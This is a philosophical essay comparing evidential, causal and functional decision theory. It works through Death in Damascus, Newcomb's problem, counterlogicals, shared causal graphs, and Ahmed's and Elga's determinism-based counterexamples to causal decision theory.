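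Demski considered whether the tickle defence could stop this investor from paying. If the investor already knew that it would pay, it could infer that the researcher had predicted payment and that there was no scandal. Refusing would then no longer be bad news, so the investor would keep its money. But Demski found this implausible, because an investor that supposed it would refuse would probably also suppose that the researcher had predicted a refusal. The defence also fails if the investor follows a rule of doing something else whenever it can prove what it will do. This rule ensures that EDT can assign a value to every option, but it also prevents the investor from knowing in advance what it will choose, which the defence requires it to know.

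## Stating causal and functional decision theory in their strongest forms

The tickle defence changes what EDT recommends by letting an agent use what it knows about itself. CDT's defenders have a similar refinement for problems in which leaning towards an act is evidence that another act would turn out better. Parts of FDT are still missing, so anyone who tests it has to supply them.

### Death in Damascus

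Gibbard and Harper introduced the best-known problem of this kind, and Levinstein and Soares use a version with money. Death meets a traveller in Damascus and tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She values her life at $1,000, and will die if she and Death are in the same city. Death chose his city yesterday by predicting hers, and can't change it. His predictions are always right, and she knows all this.

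Let p be her credence that she will flee. Since Death predicts perfectly, p is also her credence that he will be in Aleppo. Her act can't affect where he goes, so a CDT agent holds p fixed while she compares her options:

- Stay: p × $1,000
- Flee: (1 − p) × $1,000 − $1

If p starts at 0.1, staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. A procedure that acts on these figures will flee, and a critic can then say that CDT recommends paying to travel to one's own death.

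This procedure is a strawman because it ignores evidence the agent already has. She knows that she tends to do what looks best, and fleeing looks best, so she should be more than 10% confident that she will flee. She should therefore be more confident that Death will be in Aleppo. Joyce requires expected utilities to reflect all the available evidence, so the agent may not act yet.

We can follow her deliberation with Skyrms's rule, as in the earlier example with the $5 and $10 bills.

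| Step | Credence in fleeing | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | $100.00 | $899.00 |
| 1 | 0.4997 | $499.72 | $499.28 |
| 2 | 0.4995 | $499.50 | $499.50 |

She stops when the two acts have the same value, which happens when 1,000p = 1,000(1 − p) − 1, so p = 0.4995. She would reach the same point if she started 90% confident of fleeing. Other rules also lead there, as long as they make her more confident of whichever act looks better without making her certain of it at once.

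The $499.50 is the value of each act when she holds Death's location fixed and averages over the two places he might be. She actually expects to get nothing if she stays and to lose $1 if she flees, because she knows that Death will be wherever she goes.

Skipping the deliberation can matter much more than this. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose pressing is worth 10 if she isn't a psychopath and −90 if she is, refraining is worth 0, and her credence that she is a psychopath always equals her credence that she will press. If she starts out 1% confident that she will press, pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9. If she acts on this figure, she presses the button, which looks like a disaster for CDT. But if she keeps deliberating, she becomes more confident that she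 will press, and the value of pressing falls until it reaches 0 when she is 10% confident. Levinstein and Soares, who reject CDT, accept that the version of CDT that includes this deliberation gets the case nearly right, since she will probably refrain.

### What a deliberating agent should finally do

An option is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is confident she will take it. For a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable for the traveller. If she is sure she will stay, staying is worth $0 and fleeing $999. If she is sure she will flee, staying is worth $1,000 and fleeing −$1. A version of CDT that allowed only ratifiable options would leave her no option unless she could also randomise.

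Joyce and Frank Arntzenius both build on Skyrms's model. Joyce thinks the traveller may go to either city once her deliberation has settled, while Arntzenius thinks CDT then determines only what she should believe, not which act is rational. Levinstein and Soares object that a decision theory should guide what we do as well as what we think.

They also let her toss a mental coin that tells her to stay with probability 0.5005. Death is a perfect predictor, so he can foresee how it lands. She flees 49.95% of the time, as she expects to, and loses about 50 cents on average. EDT and FDT agents compare $0 for staying with −$1 for fleeing, so they stay and lose nothing.

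The difference grows with the price of the journey. If it costs $500, a CDT agent flees 25% of the time and loses $125 on average. Critics can therefore still object that the refined theory lets her pay for a journey she knows won't save her. Its defenders can reply that one of the two cities is safe, and that she has no better way to find out which. This is much the same disagreement as the one over Newcomb's problem.

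Deliberation brings EDT and CDT together less easily in Death in Damascus than Huttegger thinks it does in Newcomb's problem. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) applies his method to both problems. Deliberation ends in the same place in Newcomb's problem whichever path it takes, but in Death in Damascus the path affects where it ends. The two theories therefore agree in Death in Damascus only under further assumptions that the paper considers questionable.

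Levinstein and Soares offer two more cases against deliberational CDT. One is Ahmed's Dicing with Death, in which the traveller can buy a coin that Death can't predict. The other is their own Death on Olympus, in which going to Aleppo is free and the traveller can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If she dies there, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

| She goes to | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
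|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, Olympus pays less than either city, so no standard version of CDT recommends it, however long the agent deliberates. A CDT agent dies in one of the cities and gets nothing, while EDT and FDT agents climb Olympus and get $500. This case is a better test than the original because it doesn't rely on a crude version of CDT. I doubt it will persuade a committed two-boxer, though, because it sets dominance against average winnings, as Newcomb's problem does.

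### Causal theories that take one box

Some causalists think the usual model leaves out a cause, so they reject the critics' usual assumption that anyone who cares only about causes must take both boxes.

In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn distinguishes the act of taking a box from the decision to take it. He defines a decision as a whole state of mind, including its beliefs and desires, that ends in an intention. He suggests that in Newcomb's problem this state causes both the act and the prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, deciding to take one box then causes an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for deciding to take both. This requires no backward causation because the decision comes before both the act and the prediction.

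His model is easier to accept in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink.

Suppose you would pay $100 to avoid the illness. If you leave the decision until noon, you won't drink, because by then drinking gains you nothing and costs you the equivalent of $100. If you foresee this, you can't intend to drink, so you don't get the $10,000. But if you decide before midnight to drink and not to reconsider, you get the $10,000 and then drink the toxin, for a net gain of $9,900.

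Spohn still rejects EDT. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he thinks someone with the desire should smoke. He would advise against smoking only if the desire itself caused cancer.

Newcomb's problem is harder for Spohn because the agent may first hear about the boxes after the predictor has filled them. He answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discovers this when she deliberates, just as we may have believed for years that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. A two-boxer can add that if the agent is still free to change her mind at the boxes, she gains $1,000 by taking both. So we can't tell what Spohn's theory recommends until we specify when the agent decides and whether she can change her mind.

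Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a related theory called policy-based CDT. Its agent evaluates each policy by intervening on it:

EU(π) = E(V | do(Policy = π))

The policy is a physical feature of the agent that causes both her act and the predictor's forecast, so she takes one box. She also refuses to condition on what she has observed, as an updateless agent does. But unlike an EDT agent, she won't pay a blackmailer just because paying would be good news. In Barnett's example, a letter from an honest predictor makes paying evidence that the agent's house has no termites. Her policy doesn't affect the termites, so she keeps her money.

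An ordinary causal decision theorist will object that the agent can't now change what her policy was when the predictor examined it. Barnett answers that the influence relevant to a decision comes from having been the kind of agent who acts this way. The two sides agree about what causes what but disagree about which cause the agent should treat as hers to choose.

As Wyeth argues, unmodified CDT can also recommend one-boxing if the agent might be the predictor's simulation. The result depends on what the agent wants. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out that a simulation that cares only about itself gains nothing from either choice, because it stops existing as soon as it chooses. Such an agent has no reason to give up the $1,000. Another commenter adds that a predictor may be accurate without simulating anyone.

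This doubt doesn't save the traveller in Damascus either. Suppose she has a 50% credence that she is Death's simulation and cares only about the real traveller. If she is the simulation, Death will go to whichever city she chooses, so she wants to choose the one the real traveller will avoid. But she expects the real traveller to be as undecided as she is. Her credence that she will flee settles at 0.49975 instead of 0.4995, and the real traveller still dies.

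### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT by analogy with CDT. A CDT agent considers what depends causally on her act, while an FDT agent considers what depends "subjunctively" on the output of her decision function, meaning what would be different if that output were different.

They explain the idea with calculators. If working calculators in Paris and Tokyo both add 6288 and 1048, both show 7336. Neither causes the other's answer, but both answers depend on the same sum. If a scribe in Paris writes down what the calculator there shows, what she writes also depends on the sum, partly through ordinary causes. But if both calculators are pink, their colours are merely correlated, since buying a green one in Paris wouldn't change the one in Tokyo.

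Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a strict definition. Barnett suggests that B subjunctively depends on A if at least one of these conditions holds:

- A and B are physical events, and B depends causally on A.
- A states what an agent's decision function returns for a given input, and B follows logically from A.
- A states what an agent's decision function returns for a given input, and B describes what the agent physically does.

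To apply FDT in general, a tester still needs a rule for working out what would follow if a function returned a different output from the one it actually returns, and a criterion for when two physical systems compute the same function.

### Supposing that a function returned something else

A function has exactly one output for each input, so if an agent's function returns "one box" for some input, it is logically impossible for it to return "two boxes" instead. An FDT agent still has to consider what would happen if it did. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterlogical, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a good theory of counterlogicals.

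Barnett shows what happens if we use ordinary logic instead. Applied to Newcomb's problem, the argument is as follows:

1. Suppose the agent's function in fact returns "one box", which is worth $990,000.
2. To evaluate the alternative, she supposes that it returns "two boxes".
3. This contradicts the fact in step 1, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction.
4. So it follows that two-boxing pays $5,000,000.
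5. So FDT recommends two-boxing, which contradicts step 1.

The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem relies on a similar weakness. No defender of FDT accepts this way of evaluating options, so a test that used it would test a strawman. But the argument shows that FDT's defenders need some other rule.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision function. This still requires a counterlogical. The predictor forecasts the function she actually uses, so to get the right answer she would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the other one. Barnett thinks the agent should suppose instead that "my decision function" refers to a different function. This supposition is false but not impossible, and in the twin prisoner's dilemma her twin would still share her function.

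MacAskill objects that the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336 may have completely different laws of nature, and perhaps no atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. I don't find this comparison very reassuring, because an agent that has worked out its own choice already knows which alternatives are impossible, while the mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true.

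FDT's defenders claim that CDT has the same problem, because its followers imagine their act changing while their decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this in a passage that *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) quotes. When a CDT agent considers one-boxing, he says, she can imagine a situation in which her decision function returns "one box", as long as she holds the contents of the boxes fixed.

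We don't need a general theory of counterlogicals if the predictor runs the agent's own procedure. In the four-step version of Newcomb's problem, we call the procedure twice on the same decision-point. To find the outcome of the other choice, we replace the procedure with one that makes that choice and run the steps again. An FDT agent can use a graph that gives the same results. In comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski makes a similar point about single-player games, where the agent can pick the strategy with the highest expected value for the whole game.

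### When do two systems compute the same function?

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical system is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It might compute the negative of each sum, or a minus sign might mean "positive" in that country, in which case both calculators compute the same thing. If which algorithm a system runs depends on how we choose to interpret its output, then so does FDT's advice about a predictor who simulates the agent.

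But the choice doesn't seem to matter in this example, because on either reading both displays would have been different if the sum had been different. A simulation that prints "two" whenever the agent would take one box is as useful to a predictor as one that prints "one", provided she knows how to read it.

MacAskill's objection is stronger when too many processes match the agent's decision function. On most accounts of computation, a complicated process can run many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match her decision function, she would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice between the boxes. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must avoid this, and considers it one of the main obstacles to finding one. He adds that we may need facts about computation anyway, for instance to say which systems are conscious. He suggests that the dependences could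 be partly subjective, as a Bayesian's prior is, but accepts that having more to settle subjectively is a disadvantage.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes another puzzle. You are playing a prisoner's dilemma with someone who has been psychologically identical to you until now, and he defects. If you follow FDT, it seems you should defect too. But then your matching choices suggest that you run the same algorithm and should have cooperated. If you cooperate, your different choices suggest that you run different algorithms and should have defected. The puzzle arises only if the choices help determine whether the algorithms are the same. A test can avoid it by specifying both players' procedures and inputs before either chooses.

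### Predictors who don't model the agent

MacAskill points out that a predictor needn't run anything like the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, the predictor can do better than chance by asking where people are from. FDT would apparently treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason for accepting FDT.

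Levinstein and Soares accept a verdict of this kind. They say that if 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour, a blue-eyed FDT agent should take both. I think they are right. An agent who knows her own eye colour and the predictor's method already knows the forecast, so even an EDT agent would take both boxes. The case is harder if she doesn't know how the predictor works.

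FDT can handle this uncertainty by averaging over different graphs of what depends on what. Let g be the agent's credence that the forecast depends on her decision function and is 99% accurate. Otherwise it depends on something her function doesn't affect. One-boxing is better than two-boxing by

g × $979,000 − (1 − g) × $1,000 = g × $980,000 − $1,000

so she takes one box if g is above about 0.1%. At a credence of 50%, one-boxing is $489,000 better.

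The same calculation helps with MacAskill's complaint about sudden jumps. Suppose a physical process makes people likely to take one box and also puts money in the closed box. If it works as a lesion does, FDT recommends taking both boxes. As the process gradually becomes more complicated until it is a predictor, FDT switches to one-boxing at some point. MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make this difference.

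Demski replies that every expected utility theory has such switches. If one act is worth 1 and another 0.999, a tiny change can reverse the recommendation. In our calculation, the advantage of one-boxing changes gradually with g, even though the choice switches at 0.1%.

This reply works if the agent is gradually becoming more confident that she faces a predictor, but it is less convincing if she knows every physical detail. In that case, if dependence is all or nothing, the advantage of one-boxing jumps from −$1,000 to $979,000 at a single step. To avoid this, FDT's defenders would have to allow degrees of dependence. Demski gives an example in which 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that affects how they choose. If a Scottish agent's function had returned a different output, perhaps that 10% would have chosen differently too, and the predictor's statistics would have changed slightly.

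### Flattering FDT and caricaturing it

A tester unfairly favors FDT by deciding what depends on the decision function only after seeing which answer looks best. Psychopath Button shows how easily this can happen. Levinstein and Soares assume that being a psychopath consists partly in how one would act, so it depends on the function's output. Under this assumption, an FDT agent values pressing the button at −90 and refrains.

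They mention another model, in which the condition bypasses the agent's reasoning and makes some people press regardless of what they think. An FDT agent whose reasoning does determine whether she presses holds fixed her credence that she is a psychopath when she compares her options. If that credence is 5%, pressing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, so she presses. People without the condition now press too, so it is no longer true that only psychopaths press. FDT gets credit for refraining only if we had a reason to prefer the first model before we knew what FDT would recommend in it.

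The opposite caricature of FDT is that it applies only to perfect copies. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that FDT gives no answer to Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the prediction's dependence on the agent's procedure but doesn't remove it. In a simple case, the predictor runs the agent's procedure and reverses the forecast 1% of the time. The essay's criticism is fair when the predictor runs a different program that resembles the agent's, because nobody has said how to measure the resemblance.

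Using correlation to fill the gap changes the theory. The essay points out that if we ask how much money the agent would expect on learning that her algorithm was disposed to take one box, we are using an updateless form of EDT. If a gene causes people to take two boxes and the predictor tests only for the gene, the agent will take one box because doing so suggests that she doesn't have the gene. Under the same rule, she may also have to give up smoking in the lesion problem.

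Counting only correlations with other algorithms does not help either. Suppose an algorithm checks whether people have the lesion, and makes those who do ill and more likely to smoke. Smoking is now correlated with what that algorithm does, so smoking is again the wrong choice under the revised rule.

For a fair test, we should draw the graph of dependences before we calculate anything, and justify each arrow. If the forecast is made by running the agent's procedure, an arrow from the procedure to the forecast is easy to justify. If the forecast is based on a trait that her procedure doesn't affect, we should leave that arrow out. In cases between these two, we can report FDT's verdict with and without the arrow.

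### One graph for several theories

A critic who draws a separate graph for each theory may accidentally create a difference between the theories' verdicts. MacDermott and colleagues reduce this risk with mechanised causal graphs. Each ordinary variable in such a graph has a "mechanism", another variable that sets how the first responds to its causes. The mechanism for a decision is the agent's decision rule.

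In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's rule to her act, and another runs from her rule to the mechanism that produces the forecast. The act and the forecast both affect the payoff. All three theories can use this graph:

- **EDT:** E(V | Act = a). Learning the act tells us about the rule, and the rule tells us about the forecast, so one-boxing looks better.
- **CDT:** E(V | do(Act = a)). The intervention cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the forecast stays as it was and two-boxing looks better.
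- **FDT:** E(V | do(Rule = r)). Changing the rule changes both the act and the forecast, so one-boxing looks better.

The graph, probabilities and payoffs are the same each time, so the verdicts differ because of how each theory uses them.

MacDermott and colleagues also distinguish theories that take the agent's observations into account ("updateful") from those that don't ("updateless"). Combining this distinction with the three ways of calculating gives six theories. The table shows their verdicts, with Death in Damascus added.

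| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both | cooperate | stay |
| CDT | both | both | defect | either city |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both | cooperate | stay |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate | stay |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect | stay |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate | stay |

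In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, FDT gives a different answer from EDT and CDT because it is updateless. An updateless form of EDT or CDT would also leave the $1,000 behind, so we can't use this problem alone as evidence for subjunctive dependence.

A single graph isn't enough to represent both theories in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the two players have the same source code. If intervening on one player's rule means changing only how her own copy of the code runs, her twin stays the same, and updateless CDT defects. If it means changing what the code does wherever it runs, her twin changes too, and FDT cooperates. Because the theories disagree about an arrow in the graph, the best we can do is show both versions and say which theory uses which.

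Sjölander also builds a common framework, using equations that state how each variable depends on its causes. He proposes personal decision theory, in which agents maximise their expected utility according to their own model of what would happen to them. To compare theories, he imagines imposing each one on a whole population, perhaps through education, and measuring the results. His theory performs best under certain assumptions. But his measure already favours the policy or design standard, so someone who wants advice for an agent already in front of the boxes needn't accept it.

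A shared graph also doesn't show how an agent could learn what belongs in it. For EDT, we can record what similar agents choose and what they get. For CDT, we can assign acts at random, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignment. For updateless CDT, we can assign whole decision rules at random. For FDT, MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment that would show what would happen if a piece of code gave a different result everywhere at once.

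They suggest updateless EDT as an adequate substitute, since it needs only observed correlations and seems to differ from FDT only in problems that may be badly defined, such as Smoking Lesion. But Yudkowsky and Soares use Smoking Lesion to argue against EDT, so they have a reason to reject a substitute that differs from FDT there. Demski suspects that logical dependences may be easier to learn than they look. A robot that repeatedly played against an exact copy of itself might find it easier to conclude that it controlled the copy than to work out that they were running on separate computers. But he admits that dependences learned this way might not be the ones FDT needs.

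## Test cases that depend on deterministic laws

A CDT agent compares its options by asking what would happen if it took each one. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including the agent's choice. This makes it hard to say what would have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise. Several counterexamples to CDT rely on this difficulty, so we have to decide whether they test CDT itself or only one account of "what if" statements.

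### What would have been different

Suppose determinism is true and you didn't blink a moment ago. The past and the laws of nature guaranteed that you wouldn't, so any possible world in which you did blink has a different past or different laws. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) takes this example from the philosopher Cian Dorr and finds both possibilities very strange.

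David Lewis let the laws vary. On his account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in the A-worlds most similar to ours. Those worlds share our history until just before A, when a "small miracle", a minor breach of our laws, brings A about. Afterwards they follow our laws again. Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* illustrates the account with Richard Nixon's washing machine. If Nixon had pressed the button, perhaps one extra neuron would have fired in his brain, and his clothes would have been ready an hour later, but nothing the week before would have been different.

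Dorr and Jeremy Goodman hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. The differences may be tiny, such as in the arrangement of atoms, but they go all the way back. For most decisions it doesn't matter which account we use, since neither the laws nor the position of an atom long ago affects what we care about, but Ahmed devised bets for which it does matter.

### Betting on the Past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billie offers Suzie a choice between two bets on P. Suzie raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. Suzie is a soft determinist, so she believes both that determinism is true and that she is free.

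| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | win $1 | lose $10 |

Nothing Suzie does now can affect the world of 10 million BC, so a CDT agent in her place holds its credence in P fixed. If that credence is c, the bets are worth

- Bet 1: 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1
- Bet 2: c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10

Bet 1 is $9 better than Bet 2 whatever c is, so CDT recommends it. But if Suzie takes Bet 1 by raising her hand, nothing determined her to lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2 by lowering her hand, P is true and she wins $1. CDT therefore recommends the bet she is certain to lose, while EDT recommends the one she is certain to win.

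More deliberation doesn't help CDT here, although it did in Psychopath Button. As Suzie becomes surer that she will take Bet 1, c falls towards zero, the value of Bet 1 falls towards −$1, and the value of Bet 2 falls towards −$10. Bet 1 is the only ratifiable option. She takes it thinking that Bet 2 would have cost her $10, although she knows that everyone who takes Bet 2 wins.

Ahmed also says Bet 1 is equivalent to a ten-to-one bet that something will break the laws of nature within the next five minutes. Suzie could win the $10 only if a miracle raised her hand.

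The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, but Ahmed thinks it is stronger evidence against CDT. Everyone he tried it on, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, including defenders of CDT, who denied that their theory recommends Bet 1. Ahmed adds that many sensible people are determinists, while only a "space cadet", in Richard Jeffrey's phrase, would seriously believe that a supernatural predictor had filled a box.

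Suzie doesn't have to be certain of determinism for EDT to recommend Bet 2. Suppose her credence in determinism is q, whichever bet she takes, and that P is false if determinism is false. EDT then values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10 dollars, so it recommends Bet 2 when q is above 9/11, or about 82%. Whether determinism is true affects what she wins or loses, but not what EDT recommends. If it is false, she loses $10 by taking Bet 2.

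Ahmed also gives a version in which the laws involve chance. Suppose the laws make it 80% likely that a past state Q obtained if Suzie takes the second of two bets, and 80% likely that Q didn't obtain if she takes the first. The first bet wins $3 if Q obtained and loses $1 otherwise. The second wins $1 if Q obtained and loses $3 otherwise. CDT prefers the first bet because it pays $2 more whether or not Q obtained. Given the laws' probabilities, the expected value of taking the first bet is 0.2 × $3 − 0.8 × $1 = −$0.20, and that of taking the second is 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3 = $0.20. This version closely resembles Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, where two-boxers already accept lower average winnings, so it gives them little new reason to change their minds.

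### Betting on the Laws

Ahmed's other case is about the laws themselves. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) discusses a version in which you are a scientist finishing a paper on L, a system of deterministic laws. You are very confident that L is true, and your conclusion must either endorse it or deny it. Being right is worth 1 to you and being wrong 0, so you should obviously endorse L.

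CDT combined with Lewis's small-miracle account of counterfactuals recommends denying L. Suppose your credence in L is 95%, you are 90% confident that you will endorse L, and L's truth is independent of whether you endorse it. Suppose too that if L is false, it would have been false whatever you wrote.

| What is actually the case | Credence | Would endorsing L be right? | Would denying L be right? |
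|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and you endorse it | 85.5% | yes | yes |
| L is true and you deny it | 9.5% | no | no |
| L is false | 5% | no | yes |

In the top row, L and the past determine that you endorse L, so you could have denied it only if a small miracle had occurred. L allows no exceptions, so such a miracle would have made L false and your denial correct. In the middle row, L and the past determine that you deny L, so endorsing it would have required a miracle and would have been wrong. Endorsing L is therefore worth 0.855 and denying it 0.905. The difference is your credence that L is false, so CDT recommends denying L unless you are certain that it is true.

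If we let the past vary instead, as Dorr and Goodman do, CDT endorses L. It also takes Bet 2 in Betting on the Past, because if Suzie had chosen differently, the world of 10 million BC would have been different too. But this account has trouble with other cases. Williamson and Sandgren describe a determinist who is almost sure that the universe was once in a certain state and must endorse or deny this in print. By the same reasoning, CDT permits denying it. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment changes P so that it names the state the actual world was in yesterday. The bet is on whether the laws and that state together determine that the agent doesn't raise her arm. If she had acted differently, the laws would have been the same, and so would the answer, so CDT again prefers the bet she is certain to lose.

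### Elga's proof

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that a large family of theories can't avoid this pattern. He uses two problems in which an agent either raises its hand or keeps it down. D is the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are exceptionless laws of nature, and the agent's credence in D is above one half. The agent has the same credences in both problems but different values.

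- In Betting on the Laws, raising the hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. Being right is worth 1 and being wrong is worth 0.
- In Newcomb on the Past, H says that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent raises its hand. The truth of H is worth M to the agent, and keeping its hand down is worth T.

H plays the part of the million, and keeping the hand down plays the part of taking both boxes. Elga shows that three premises can't all be true:

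- **Bet:** Betting on the Laws is possible, and in every such case the agent should endorse D.
- **Two-box:** Newcomb on the Past is possible, and in every such case the agent should keep its hand down.
- **Suppositional:** Some suppositional theory gives the right verdict in every case of both kinds.

In a suppositional theory, the value of an option is the average value of the possible worlds in which the agent takes it, weighted by the agent's probabilities for those worlds on the supposition that it takes the option. EDT, which supposes an act by conditioning on it, is a suppositional theory. So are the standard versions of CDT, which use counterfactuals or dependency hypotheses instead.

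Elga uses letters for the unknown probabilities on each supposition:

| Supposing that the agent | H and D true | H true, D false | H false, D true | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raises its hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| keeps its hand down | 0 | d | e | f |

Each row adds up to 1. The zeros are there because, if D is true, the agent raises its hand exactly when H is true. The proof has three steps:

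1. Endorsing D is worth a, and denying it is worth d + f. Bet therefore requires a > d + f.
2. In Newcomb on the Past, raising the hand is worth M(a + b), and keeping it down is worth Md + T. Two-box requires keeping it down to be worth more however small T is compared with M, so a + b can't exceed d.
3. So a is at most d − b. Together with step 1, this gives d + f < d − b, so b + f is negative, which is impossible for two probabilities.

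To see where the conflict comes from, suppose the agent's credence is 95% in D and 50% in H. If the agent holds the past fixed, then a + b = 0.5 and d = 0.5. Endorsing D is then worth at most 0.5 and denying it is worth at least 0.5, so Bet fails. If the agent holds the laws fixed, then a = 0.95 and d is at most 0.05. Raising the hand is then better when M is much larger than T, so Two-box fails.

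The agent can't hold its credences in both H and D fixed. If supposing either act leaves them unchanged, then d = a + b, and a and e both equal the agent's credence in D. The lower row sums to 1, so 2a + b + f = 1, and the agent's credence in D is at most one half. The conflict therefore arises whenever an agent thinks a particular deterministic theory is more likely true than false, whether or not the theory is true.

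EDT's defenders simply reject Two-box. Elga thinks that defenders of CDT can reject any of the premises, but at a cost each time.

### Keeping the laws in place

Williamson and Sandgren want CDT to treat the truth of L as independent of the agent's choice. They offer two ways to do this, and Elga classes both as rejecting Suppositional.

One option is to allow impossible worlds, in which L holds and the past is the same as ours, but you do something that L and the past rule out. The philosopher Daniel Nolan had already argued for such worlds from the way we talk about everyday events. If you had dropped a cup, it might have broken, but Newtonian physics would not have been false and the early universe would not have been different. Williamson and Sandgren require the most similar worlds to contain as few impossibilities as possible, which excludes worlds in which you both endorse L and don't.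 Endorsing L is then right exactly when L is true, so endorsing it is worth 0.95 and denying it is worth 0.05. Impossible worlds also let the agent give some probability to the two combinations that have zero probability in Elga's proof.

The alternative is to consider only possible worlds and read the bet as being about the actual world. If L is true of this world, it would still have been true of this world if you had denied it. A critic can insist that the bet is about whichever world you would have been in. Williamson and Sandgren reply that on this reading you don't face a genuine decision, because your act could affect which dependency hypothesis is true.

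Both repairs leave Betting on the Past unsolved, because they also hold P fixed and Bet 1 still looks $9 better. Williamson and Sandgren give a simpler counterexample to the version about the actual world. Their bet costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you actually don't, but you get nothing by declining, so anyone who takes the bet loses $10. If you are 10% confident that you will take it, CDT values taking it at 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $10 = $89. This value falls as deliberation makes you more confident that you will take the bet, but it doesn't reach zero until you are about 91% confident.

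### Ignoring outcomes that would break the laws

In a companion paper, *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) discuss such a bet. Simone can bet on a proposition about the past that she is 99% confident is true. If it is true, she wins a car worth $10,000, and if it is false, she loses $10. But she knows that if it is true, it and the laws of nature together determine that she won't bet. On her initial credences, CDT values betting at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, although she is certain to lose $10 if she bets.

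Sandgren and Williamson think it may be true that she would win the car if she bet, but that this gives her no reason to bet, because she could win it only in a world with different laws. Their Selective Causal Decision Theory removes such outcomes before it calculates expected utilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(K | K does not rule out a) × U(K and a)

K ranges over dependency hypotheses, as in Lewis's sum. Betting is now worth −$10 to Simone, and not betting is worth $0. In Betting on the Past, Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent knows of no outcome that would break the laws, so nothing is removed and the theory recommends taking both boxes.

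The selective theory rejects Two-box. In Newcomb on the Past, suppose the agent receives $1,000,000 if H is true and $1,000 for keeping the hand down. We again assume credences of 95% in D and 50% in H, and treat the two as independent. After we remove the impossible combinations, raising the hand has an expected value of about $952,000 and keeping it down about $49,000, so the theory favors raising it. In Betting on the Laws, the theory needs one of the repairs from the other paper to endorse D.

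The main difficulty for Sandgren and Williamson's theory is how sure an agent must be that an outcome would break the laws before ignoring it. Suppose Suzie is only 99% confident that P determines which bet she takes. If ignoring an outcome requires certainty, she should take Bet 1, as in Newcomb's problem. If high credence is enough, she should take Bet 2. If she must know that the outcome would break the laws, the answer depends on what she knows. Sandgren and Williamson don't choose among these rules, so their theory doesn't settle what someone who is almost sure of determinism should do.

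### Mixing evidential and causal reasoning

Kment avoids this threshold by combining EDT and CDT. He holds that an agent should keep fixed whatever it knows its decision does not causally affect, and should assess each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow that option. Bet 1 then loses $1, because those facts allow it only if P is false, and Bet 2 wins $1, because they allow it only if P is true.

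He shows that his rule amounts to a weighted average:

U(a) = w × EDT's value + (1 − w) × CDT's value

The weight w is the agent's credence that the unaffected facts settle whether it does a, given that they allow a. EDT's value is calculated on the assumption that these facts do settle this, and CDT's on the assumption that they don't.

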